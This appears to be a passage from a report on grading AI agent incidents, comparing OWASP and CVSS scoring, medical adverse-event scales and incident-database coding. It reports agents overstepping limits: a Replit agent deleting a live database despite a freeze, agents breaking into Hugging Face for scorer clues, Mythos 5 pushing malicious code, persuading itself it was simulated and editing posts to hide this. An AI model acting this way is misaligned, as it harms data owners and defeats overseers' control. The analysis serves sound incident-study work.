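T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default. The assessor adds the uplift to B and multiplies the total by 1, 0.83 or 0.67, depending on the strength of the safeguards.

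In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant towards inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1, but the factors total 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98, and the final score is 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. That is good advice, and it fits the Replit case, where separating the databases did more than any change to the deletion command could have.

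The scores themselves are less convincing. The base scores in OWASP's ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover every category from low to critical. After the uplift, seven are critical and the other three are high, so the scores are of little help in deciding what to fix first.

OWASP's treatment of safeguards is also odd, because it calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor" but the last step of its scoring can take the result far below that. Its first example has a base score of 9.4 and a final score of 9.9, but would score 6.6 with strong safeguards. OWASP also rightly warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10, but its own formula adds up ten ratings that have the same weakness.

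For incidents, AIVSS has much the same gaps as CVSS. Its calculation still starts from a base score that assumes an attacker. OWASP describes an agent that misunderstands an instruction to clear a cache and deletes a computer's root directory, which is close to what happened at Replit, but lists this among its "attack scenarios". The ten factors describe the agent's abilities, which don't change when it deletes a database, and none of them covers what the agent knew or what a person wanted.

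OWASP has not yet shown that the system works in practice. It calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and says it needs data from real deployments to calibrate it. Version 0.8 takes account of more than 1,000 public comments and includes a survey of contributors, but its worked examples are hypothetical, and OWASP has not reported any test in it of whether independent assessors reach the same score. They may well agree less often than they do with CVSS, since each has ten more judgements to make. OWASP is also working on a companion method that uses decision trees to choose a response. This may be more useful because it would not turn those judgements into a decimal score.

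### Rating the weakness

CVSS is still useful in an agent incident for rating the weakness that made it possible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited software flaws that would be just as dangerous if a criminal exploited them. Other companies that run the same software can use a base score to judge how urgently to repair it, even before anyone establishes what the agents knew.

CVSS fits missing safeguards less well. Replit's shared database can count as a flaw, because someone who took control of the agent could have used it to destroy live data. But the unenforced freeze only failed to stop a command and gave nobody access to anything. Wunder and colleagues asked participants to score two weaknesses of this kind, which make an attack easier but do no damage by themselves and so should score zero under FIRST's rules. Fewer than one participant in ten gave either weakness a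 zero, and one participant admitted picking metric values to force a low score.

An incident record that includes a CVSS score should therefore state which weakness the score rates and list all the metric values, which CVSS writes as a short string. For Replit, the entry could read "development and production shared one database; CVSS 3.1 base score 8.1 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:H)". An engineer who thinks the access route was local can then see that they disagree with AV:N, the value for network access. If the entry were only "Replit deletion: 8.1", the score would look like a measurement of what Lemkin lost.

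## Grading severity as medicine grades adverse events

Medicine has scales for how much harm an event did, which a CVSS score doesn't measure because it rates a weakness. When a patient falls ill during treatment, doctors and drug companies ask how severe the event was, whether it is serious enough to report quickly, whether the drug caused it and whether somebody made an error. They record the answers separately, whereas a label such as "accident" combines several of them.

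### Severity and seriousness

Cancer trials grade harm using the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE)* (2025), now in version 6.0. It defines an adverse event as an unfavourable and unintended sign, symptom or disease that occurs around the time of treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. A doctor can therefore grade a patient's anaemia before knowing its cause.

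| Grade | General guideline | Anaemia, by haemoglobin level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild; few or no symptoms, no treatment needed | Below normal, down to 10 g/dL |
| 2 | Moderate; minor treatment needed, or difficulty with tasks such as shopping | Below 10, down to 8 g/dL |
| 3 | Severe, without immediate danger to life; hospital stay needed, or difficulty with washing or eating | Below 8 g/dL, or transfusion needed |
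| 4 | Danger to life; urgent treatment needed | As in the general guideline |
| 5 | Death | Death |

A patient has to meet only one of a grade's criteria. Several criteria depend on what treatment the patient needs, whether or not they get it, so someone who refuses a transfusion can still have grade 3 anaemia. Each listed adverse event has its own criteria, and some do not use every grade. Lymph node pain, for example, has no grade above 3.

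"Severe" and "serious" mean much the same in everyday English, but drug regulators use them differently. The usual example comes from ICH, the international council where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. A severe headache is intense but usually minor medically, so it need not be a serious event.

Seriousness depends on outcomes. An adverse event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens the patient's life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or involves a birth defect. *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of ICH guidance on medicines already on sale, also counts events as serious if they might need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. For example, convulsions can count even if the patient never goes to hospital.

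The test determines what a company must report. An event is unexpected if the product's labelling does not cover it or describes something milder. The company generally has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. If it is unsure whether an event was expected, it should treat the event as unexpected. If new information changes a case from non-serious to serious, the 15 days run from the date the company received that information.

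### A scale for data loss

A scale for lost data could follow the same pattern. The one below is only a draft, and nobody has tested it.

| Grade | Data loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody notices any effect, and nobody needs to restore anything |
| 2 | Some data in use is missing; a routine restore is enough, or people can easily recreate it |
| 3 | Most of a live dataset is missing, or some records are gone for good; someone must carry out a recovery, but the whole dataset is in no immediate danger of permanent loss |
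| 4 | Most of a live dataset is in immediate danger of permanent loss; urgent action needed |
| 5 | Most or all of a live dataset is permanently lost |

Before Lemkin tried the rollback, the Replit deletion was a provisional grade 4. The live database was empty, and the only information about recovery was the agent's statement that it had destroyed every version. Grade 5 would have been premature because nobody had attempted a recovery. The OECD monitor's entry in effect gave the deletion a grade 5.

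The successful rollback showed that the data had been recoverable all along. Under the FDA guidance, "life-threatening" means that the patient was actually at risk of death at the time, and it excludes events that "hypothetically might have caused death" had they been worse. By the same reasoning, the final grade for Replit should be 3. When a database has a sound backup, waiting to restore it does not make the loss worse. A violent allergic reaction is different because the patient can die while waiting for treatment, so it counts as life-threatening even though adrenaline usually stops it. If the backup had been about to expire, grade 4 would have been right.

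Recovering the data does not lower the grade any further. Trials usually report the highest grade an event reached and note separately whether the patient recovered. The entry for Replit would read "grade 3, recovered". The record would also include the provisional grade and the reason for changing it.

The deletion would also count as serious under an equivalent test, because without the rollback the loss would have been permanent. In other cases, the grade and the seriousness would differ. If an agent deletes one patient's allergy record and hospital staff can easily re-enter it, the data loss is grade 2 at most, but the event may be very serious if a doctor prescribes penicillin before anyone notices.

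### Causality

Doctors often cannot tell whether a drug caused an event or the patient would have fallen ill anyway. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes two common ways of judging this. One is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala. An assessor uses deliberately loose guidelines to weigh the whole case and rate the link as certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (pending more information) or unassessable.

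The other method, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, is a scored questionnaire. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and liver injury, lists the questions and the rules for answering them. An answer of "do not know" always scores zero. The last column applies the questions to the Replit deletion, with the agent in place of the drug.

| Question | Yes | No | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
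| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
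| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, and 1 to 4 means it possibly did. The Replit deletion scores 3, so the agent "possibly" caused it. Full logs might rule out every other cause and add two points, but a total of 5 is still only "probable". The shared database would not lower the score, because LiverTox says a factor that makes a patient more susceptible is not an alternative cause.

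This result is much too cautious. The agent reported running the command, the records disappeared, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. An assessor using the WHO-UMC categories could reasonably choose "probable" now and "certain" after reading the logs. Naranjo's questions are useful when nobody can watch the mechanism, as is usual with a drug inside a patient, but a log of commands often shows the mechanism directly.

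It is harder to determine why an agent issued the command, and some of Naranjo's questions are useful again here. Doctors seldom give a patient a suspect drug twice, but investigators can resample the agent's response as often as they like after withdrawing an instruction, restoring it, strengthening it or replacing it with irrelevant text as a placebo.

The Naranjo method also has a rule for cases with more than one suspected drug. The assessor scores each drug separately, treats the one with the highest score as the cause, and considers whether the drugs interacted. Choosing a single cause for the Replit incident would be a mistake. It is better described as an interaction between the agent and the gaps in the platform's safeguards, because the agent could not have deleted live data without those gaps.

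### Errors and near misses

An adverse event can happen without anyone making a mistake, since a correctly prescribed drug can still harm a patient. To grade mistakes, many hospitals use an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The categories below come from NCC MERP (2022), and the database equivalents are illustrations.

| Category | Medication | Database equivalent |
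|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Test sessions can reach live data |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The platform refuses the agent's command |
| C | Reached the patient without harm | The agent deletes live records that nobody uses |
| D | Reached the patient, who needed monitoring or treatment to make sure of no harm | Staff step in before any user loses anything |
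| E | Temporary harm that required treatment | Users lose data until someone restores it |
| F | Temporary harm and a hospital stay | A long outage with specialist recovery |
| G | Permanent harm | Some data is gone for good |
| H | Treatment needed to keep the patient alive | Emergency work saves the whole service |
| I | Death | The service never returns |

The Replit deletion belongs in category E rather than D because the live database was empty for a time before the rollback prevented a permanent loss. The shared database on its own was category A.

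The index has separate categories for hazards (A), errors that somebody caught (B) and errors that reached the patient without doing harm (C and D). Someone recording AI incidents might label all of these "no harm". When Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public project during AISI's exercise, its proposal reached a real maintainer, who refused it. That is closer to D than to B, because only the judgement of someone outside the exercise prevented harm.

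The letters do not strictly rank severity. A patient in category H may recover completely, even though the harm in category G, one letter lower, is permanent. The more harmful categories also include errors that "may have contributed to" the outcome, so the error did not necessarily cause a death recorded in category I. An incident record that adopts the index still needs separate entries for severity and cause.

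### Error, misuse and overdose

Drug-safety reporting records intent, but only the intent of people. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines a medication error as an unintended failure in treatment that harms or could harm the patient. Off-label use is intentional use for a medical purpose outside the terms of the drug's approval, as when a doctor prescribes it for a different disease. Misuse is intentional and inappropriate use outside those terms. A separate category covers misusing a drug to affect someone else, for example to make an assault easier.

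An overdose is a dose above the recommended maximum, so the word applies whether a nurse misread a label or a patient wanted to die. The agency tells companies to keep intentional overdoses apart from medication errors. This choice affects the statistics. For example, Mouton and colleagues did not count intentional overdoses as adverse drug reactions in the hospital survey that supplied their cases.

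The company that sells the drug usually makes the first judgement. The FDA guidance asks it to decide whether a case is an error, misuse, an overdose or off-label use, taking the product's labelling into account. That gives the company some room to blame the patient or the doctor. But it must also keep the original reporter's words, avoid adding inferences, and clearly label its own assessment. A regulator who disagrees can then go back to what the reporter wrote.

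AI developers could adopt this practice with almost no extra work. A record of the Replit case would keep Lemkin's description, the agent's messages and Replit's classification in separate fields, so that a later reader could reject the classification without losing the evidence.

The medical categories also cover much of what people do with agents. A deployer who sets the wrong permissions has made an error, one who puts a coding agent in charge of payroll in good faith has used it off-label, and a user who directs an agent against a stranger has misused it to harm someone else. None of these categories covers an agent that reads an instruction and breaks it. Drugs can't do this, so misbehaviour has to be added as a separate category.

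### How often clinicians agree

*Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* (Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of the cancer grades. Two clinicians independently graded 17 symptoms in each of 1,013 cancer patients from 11 hospitals in ten countries. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their grades are unrelated. Among the 512 patients whose clinicians worked without a questionnaire from the patient, the correlation ranged from 0.465 for memory problems to 0.801 for pain.

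Percentage agreement alone would have hidden some of this disagreement. The two clinicians gave the same grade for memory in 72% of those patients, slightly more often than for pain. But in over half of the patients, neither clinician had recorded a memory problem of grade 1 or higher. When most cases are trivial, raters can agree most of the time and still disagree about the ones that matter. A study of AI incidents that reports only percentage agreement would have the same weakness.

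In the other half of the trial, clinicians could see the patient's own answers to a questionnaire while grading. Agreement rose for 13 of the 17 symptoms, most for memory, irritability and concentration. It fell for diarrhoea, from 0.758 to 0.692. Wintner and colleagues suggest that the diarrhoea grade already rests on fairly objective criteria, such as how often the patient goes to the toilet, and that the extra information gave clinicians more to interpret. These results are a reason to ask the people affected by an AI incident what they lost before a developer grades it, and to use countable criteria where possible. For example, "most of a live dataset" in the draft scale would be better as a percentage.

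Clinicians also disagree because the grades combine how bad a symptom is with how much treatment it needs, and because words like "mild" have no precise definition. The draft scale for data loss has both faults.

Tailoring a severity scale to its subject improves agreement between graders, though perhaps not by much. In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, pairs of observers graded 240 events in newborns. They gave the same grade in 56% of cases before they had a scale designed for newborns and in 63% with it.

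Agreement about causes varies far more. Studies usually report it as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgement and method | Cases | Assessors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, WHO-UMC categories | 48 | Four, two for each case | 0.61 |
| Cause, Liverpool flowchart, same cases | 48 | Four, two for each case | 0.27 |
| Cause, Liverpool flowchart, by its developers | 37 | Seven | 0.43 |
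| Cause, Naranjo score, liver injuries | 225 | Two | 0.17 |
| Cause, liver-specific scale, same injuries | 225 | Two | 0.71 |
| Whether someone could have avoided the reaction | 50 | Six | 0.31 |

The first two rows come from Mouton and colleagues, who compared the WHO-UMC system with a flowchart that researchers in Liverpool had adapted from Naranjo's questions. The loose WHO-UMC system did better than the explicit flowchart, which is surprising because Naranjo's original study had found that a fixed list of questions improved agreement. The sample was small, and the plausible range for the WHO-UMC figure runs from 0.43 to 0.80. But all four assessors felt that the flowchart pushed them towards "probable" when they thought a drug had definitely caused the reaction. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* gives the developers'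 own figure for the flowchart.

According to LiverTox's summary, the same two reviewers agreed on 45% of liver injuries when they used Naranjo's general questions, but on 72% of the same injuries when they used a scale written for the liver. Likewise, separate scales for deleted data and intrusions would probably work better than a single scale for every AI incident.

The final row comes from *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* and describes a version still under development. Of these questions, whether someone could have avoided a reaction is the closest to whether an agent's information "should have shown" the limits of its authority. The low figure suggests that classifiers may often disagree about misbehaviour even when they have the same facts.

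### Where the comparison breaks down

A medical grade describes one patient. An agent can harm many parties to different degrees, as the Hugging Face intrusion did, and the cancer criteria have no rule for combining those harms. Adding the grades would be meaningless, since three people with headaches do not equal one person in hospital. The simplest solution is to grade each affected party, then report the highest grade and the number of parties at each level. Grading the intrusion would also require a scale for confidentiality, because copying a private code repository destroys nothing and would score zero for data loss.

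Medical grading can also compare a patient's results with their own baseline. Under the National Cancer Institute (NCI) criteria, a raised count of certain white blood cells qualifies for grade 1 only if it is above both the normal limit and the patient's own earlier level. *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events* describes grading patients whose results were already abnormal as one of the problems that version 6.0 set out to address. A database a few days old has barely any baseline, and its owner may not know which records were complete or accurate before an agent changed them.

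The most important difference between an agent and a drug is that an agent pursues a task. If a pharmacist notices a wrong prescription and throws the tablets away, those tablets pose no further danger. But an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, as the agent at PocketOS did. A blocked command therefore belongs in category B only if the agent then stopped. If it kept trying, the record should include every attempt, because the next safeguard might not have worked.

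### Whether severity should decide what gets investigated

Hospitals cannot investigate every incident in depth. Under its 2015 Serious Incident Framework, England's National Health Service largely prioritised those with the worst outcomes. In 2022 NHS England replaced that framework with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which has no general category of "serious incident". Each organisation now writes a plan based on its own record of incidents and concentrates on those from which it can learn most. Some investigations remain compulsory, including those into deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care.

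The case for the change is that outcomes depend partly on luck. The same wrong dose may kill a frail patient and leave a healthy one unharmed, though the hospital could learn as much from either. Investigating every severe fall may also reveal little after the first few. But a family whose relative was severely harmed may reasonably expect an investigation, even if the hospital thinks it has nothing new to learn. Discretion also makes it easier for an organisation to avoid investigating an embarrassing case, and a fixed threshold is simpler for outsiders to check.

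For AI agents, the English approach seems better, as long as the highest grades always lead to an investigation. Severity should still determine how quickly people respond and whom they notify. But an investigation threshold based on harm alone might exclude the Replit deletion, because the loss affected one small company and was recovered, even though the incident raised the question of why an agent had ignored a plain instruction.

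Grading by outcome alone would also have missed the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The activity would have received a low grade because no outside company was known to have suffered harm from it. A rule based on learning would at least have given staff a reason to examine it more closely, though they might still have let the test continue.

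## How AI incident databases record intent and severity

People who classify AI incidents for public databases work mostly from news stories, which seldom include an agent's instructions or reasoning trace. They still have to fill in fields for intent and severity, which researchers then use to look for trends.

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection, opened in November 2020 and had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, according to Hoffmann. It accepts reports of near misses as well as harm. It also hosts several classification schemes, though Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database.

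### Three ways to record intent

One early scheme came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed the result. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the wording of the scheme's "Probable level of intent" field and the results for 100 incidents.

| Value | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
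| Accident | The harm probably "arose from the system acting in an unexpected way" | 72 |
| Deliberate or expected | The system probably "acted more or less as expected" in the eyes of someone responsible for it | 4 |
| Unclear | The evidence is "contradictory or too thin" for either label | 24 |

Despite its name, the field is mostly about expectation. OpenAI did not expect its agents to break into Hugging Face, so the intrusion would be an accident under this wording. So would the deletion at DataTalks.Club, where an agent relied on an out-of-date record. Whether the agents knew their limits does not affect the classification. "Deliberate or expected" also puts a company that wants to do harm in the same category as one that only foresees how its system will behave, although these are separate rungs on the intent ladder.

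Read literally, the definition classifies a successful prompt injection attack as an accident, because the attacker is not responsible for the system and the people who are responsible did not expect it to follow an outsider's instructions.

CSET's successor scheme, which the database calls CSETv1, changed how annotators record harm. Sidhu and colleagues say it separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. Hoffmann adds that the harm must be directly linked to the system's behaviour. These changes improve how harm is recorded, but they don't help annotators assess the agent's state of mind.

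A second approach comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks. Its causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (the main cause), intent and timing. An automated tool applied them to 988 incidents, and the AI Incident Database lists the results under *MIT*. The tool classified AI as the main cause of 699 incidents and a human as the main cause of 281. It marked 416 incidents as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as "other".

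Intent here means whether the harm was "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". An incident is coded "AI, intentional" when the AI's own decisions or actions were the main cause and the outcome was expected. The definition does not specify whose goal or expectation counts. The Hugging Face intrusion was intentional if the agents' goal and expectation count, because they broke in to get clues about the scorer, but unintentional if OpenAI's count.

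The taxonomy's example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive, which suggests that a designer's intent is enough. Only 289 incidents had a main cause other than AI, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional ones must be "AI, intentional". It seems unlikely that the AI itself chose to do harm in all 127, so the totals also suggest that a designer's intent is enough.

This field has no specific category for recklessness. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It knew harm was possible but did not expect it. The case could be classified as "Other", but that category also covers cases where the source leaves intent unclear, so readers could not tell a finding of recklessness from missing information.

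If an agent frees up disk space by knowingly deleting a customer's only backup, the loss is intentional under the MIT wording but a side effect under Ward and colleagues' definition. For known side effects like this, the MIT result is probably more useful in an incident record because it is closer to what lawyers mean by knowledge.

Hoffmann takes a third approach and classifies incidents by how the harm came about. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 coded incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

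| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and bias |
| AI misuse | Failures of human oversight |
| Attacks on AI systems | Integration harm, where a working system does damage because of where people use it |

This solves the problem with prompt injection, which counts as an attack on an AI system and so as intentional. It works less well for the Hugging Face intrusion. No person meant the harm, so the intrusion has to be classed as unintentional harm, and the nearest mechanism is "AI failure", which also covers faulty facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests. But the agents succeeded in taking over another company's servers, so they hardly failed in the way a bad classifier does. Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once, and a coder could add a failure of human oversight because of the alert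 that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June. Neither label would record that agents had noted a limit and crossed it.

### Near misses and severity grades

CSETv0 also grades overall severity from negligible to critical. Every grade above negligible includes harm that nearly happened. "Moderate", for example, applies if property or financial interests were materially affected "or nearly so affected". Readers therefore need a separate field, "Harm nearly missed?", to tell actual severity from potential severity. Annotators marked that field unclear for 44 of the 100 incidents.

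The severity of the Replit deletion is hard to grade. Because the data was restored, the incident fits "negligible", which means minor expense or inconvenience that is easy to remedy. But Lemkin nearly lost the records for good, and judged by that risk, the incident should be graded minor or moderate.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts the dividing line at harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms incidents and potential dangers hazards. In the full definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident occurs when the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm:

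- (a) injury or harm to health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights or of certain legal protections;
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

More severe events are serious incidents or disasters. Hazards also have a higher grade, the serious hazard, which techUK, a British trade association, describes as one that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster".

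This definition does not cover intent. "Development, use or malfunction" describes the AI system's part in the event, and an agent can exceed its authority while it is in use and working properly. The OECD counts near misses and standing conditions, such as Replit's shared database, as hazards. The EchoLeak demonstration would be a hazard under the OECD's rule because no customer is known to have been harmed, but it could still enter the AI Incident Database as a near miss.

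Another MIT project, the AI Incident Tracker, rates severity in more detail. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, it grades every incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Separate grades are a good idea because an intrusion may seriously violate privacy without costing much money. But "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident whose financial losses went unreported gets the same financial grade as one that caused none.

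A language model assigns these grades. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model first summarised the news reports and listed the harms. It then graded those harms without seeing the journalists' commentary, because that commentary had contributed to mistakes. This is a sensible precaution against dramatic writing, but any harm the first step missed could not affect the grade.

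Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale, and a few were much further off. Disagreement was more common for kinds of harm that are hard to count.

MIT now reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. The comparison is hard to use until then, because a tool can match human experts and still be unreliable if the experts rarely agree. How often experts agree can depend heavily on the method they use, as it did when clinicians assessed the causes of liver injuries.

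### Warning levels for loss of control

Some schemes grade an incident by what it may be a sign of. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (February 2026) proposed a warning system in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. They define loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results.

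Four of the system's seven indicators are forms of conduct towards people: scheming, manipulation, deception, and self-preserving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. The other three are unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an objective that nobody intended), and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

| Level | Main criteria, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
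| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work; harm on a large scale |

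The criteria do not include damage until level 4. An agent that repeatedly deceives its users without causing damage could reach level 3, while a single agent that wipes a hospital's records by mistake might not meet any of the indicators. This is reasonable for an early warning, but it makes the levels a poor measure of harm.

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scheme to that summer's intrusions. It placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at level 2, on the grounds that the behaviour had reached real systems and every incident involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

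The published criteria also support other levels. All the intrusions began in evaluations, which is an argument for level 1, though the evaluations were plainly not well controlled. In the Hugging Face case, the institute also named goal misgeneralisation, bringing the total to two indicators in the same system, which is a criterion for level 3. In the AISI case, it named three indicators (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which matches a criterion for level 4. Mythos 5 had also edited its earlier posts to make them seem harmless, which looks like concealment.

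The best argument for level 2 is that a case may have to meet all of a level's criteria. Level 4's first criterion is widespread incidents in real use, and a handful of test runs hardly qualifies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also designed the levels to describe the overall state of risk, which one bad case might not change. But they join the criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet, and two assessors who agree on every fact could rate it two levels apart.

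### How the summer's intrusions were coded

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and classifies them automatically. The OECD says the entries should not be reported as its official views. The monitor created at least ten entries about the Hugging Face intrusion, and their explanations differ.

The OECD's first entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dates from 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. It attributes the breach to "malfunction or misuse", a fair summary of what outsiders knew then. A day later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) changed this to "malfunction during testing" and classed the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure.

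Misuse reappears as an explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), from 28 July, which cites "malfunction and misuse" and classifies the harm as damage to property. Another entry from that day, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment* (2026), wrongly names ChatGPT as the system involved. By 6 August, the explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) was "development and use".

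Neither "misuse" nor "malfunction" describes the intrusion well. Misuse normally involves a person who uses a system to do harm, and investigators found no such person. Malfunction suggests that something broke, but the agents pursued the target effectively, though with bad judgement.

The monitor is just as inconsistent about Anthropic's intrusions. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) attributes them to the system's "use", while the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes them to "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach the internet, but not why they carried on despite signs that their targets were real.

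Human editors write the AI Incident Database's entries, and they are more careful about facts still in dispute. *Incident 1604* (2026) says that OpenAI's models "allegedly" reached Hugging Face's systems, and it names OpenAI as developer, deployer and one of the harmed parties. *Incident 1628* (2026), on Mythos 5's malicious package, lists both Anthropic and Irregular as deployers. As of 24 November, neither entry had coding for intent or severity.

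| Intrusion | Coded by | Kind of event or cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | AI Incident Database | One incident; intent not coded | Not coded |
| Hugging Face | OECD monitor | Incident; malfunction, misuse or use, depending on the entry | "AI incident", the lowest grade of actual harm, in the first two entries |
| Hugging Face | Institute for Security and Technology | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | Level 2 |
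| Anthropic's tests | AI Incident Database | Three incidents from the July disclosure; intent not coded | Not coded |
| Anthropic's tests | OECD monitor | Incident; use or malfunction, depending on the entry | Not graded |
| Anthropic's tests | Institute for Security and Technology | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Level 2 |
| AISI's test | Institute for Security and Technology | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | Level 2 |

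The AI Incident Database's entry on the AISI test, *Incident 1633* (2026), lists software developers and project maintainers as harmed, although according to its description nobody identified any real-world harm. The entry is consistent with the database's rule, which allows near misses, but anyone who counts the harmed parties would overestimate the known harm.

The label "misbehaviour" depends on whether the agents knew, or should have known, that they were exceeding their authority, and none of these bodies recorded that.

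### Why the records disagree

The main reason is a lack of evidence. The best evidence of what the Hugging Face agents knew came from reasoning traces, which METR and OpenAI described on 26 August, more than five weeks after the first OECD entry. Nobody publishes comparable evidence for most incidents. Hoffmann adds that a database built on journalism overrepresents the incidents that attract attention.

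Human coders seem to mark intent as unclear more often than automated tools do. CSET's annotators left intent unclear in 24% of their incidents, whereas the automated MIT classification used "other" in about 1%. The two sets of incidents and the definitions differ, and a deepfake scam has a more obvious motive than a faulty algorithm. Still, news stories seem unlikely to have become that much more informative about intent. The automated tool probably labels many incidents as intentional or unintentional when a careful person would leave intent unclear.

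Automation can also leave a mistake in place after better evidence arrives. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that an event takes whichever label, incident or hazard, is most common among its news articles. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard. A detailed correction may therefore not change the label if a larger number of early stories repeat the same mistake.

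Classification also depends on an article's subject. On 3 October the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a former OpenAI engineer's public warning as a hazard. In its explanation, the monitor mentioned an attack by rogue agents on another AI company, apparently Hugging Face, but then stated that no actual harm had been reported. It had already classified that attack as an incident several times.

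Using a developer's model to classify that developer's own incidents is also a possible conflict of interest. The OECD says OpenAI's o3-mini generates each entry's details, including severity, so an OpenAI model may have described OpenAI's own incident. Mylius's tool used a Claude model on a database that now contains Claude's intrusions. Nothing suggests that either model was lenient, and the OECD's entries describe OpenAI's agent as "rogue". Running a sample of entries through another developer's model would be an easy check.

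Some disagreement would remain even with perfect evidence, because the categories overlap. The Hugging Face intrusion could fit at least three of the MIT risk subdomains listed in the AI Incident Database: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks. The first two count as failures of AI safety, but cyberattacks come under malicious actors, so choosing that subdomain would imply that a person was behind the intrusion.

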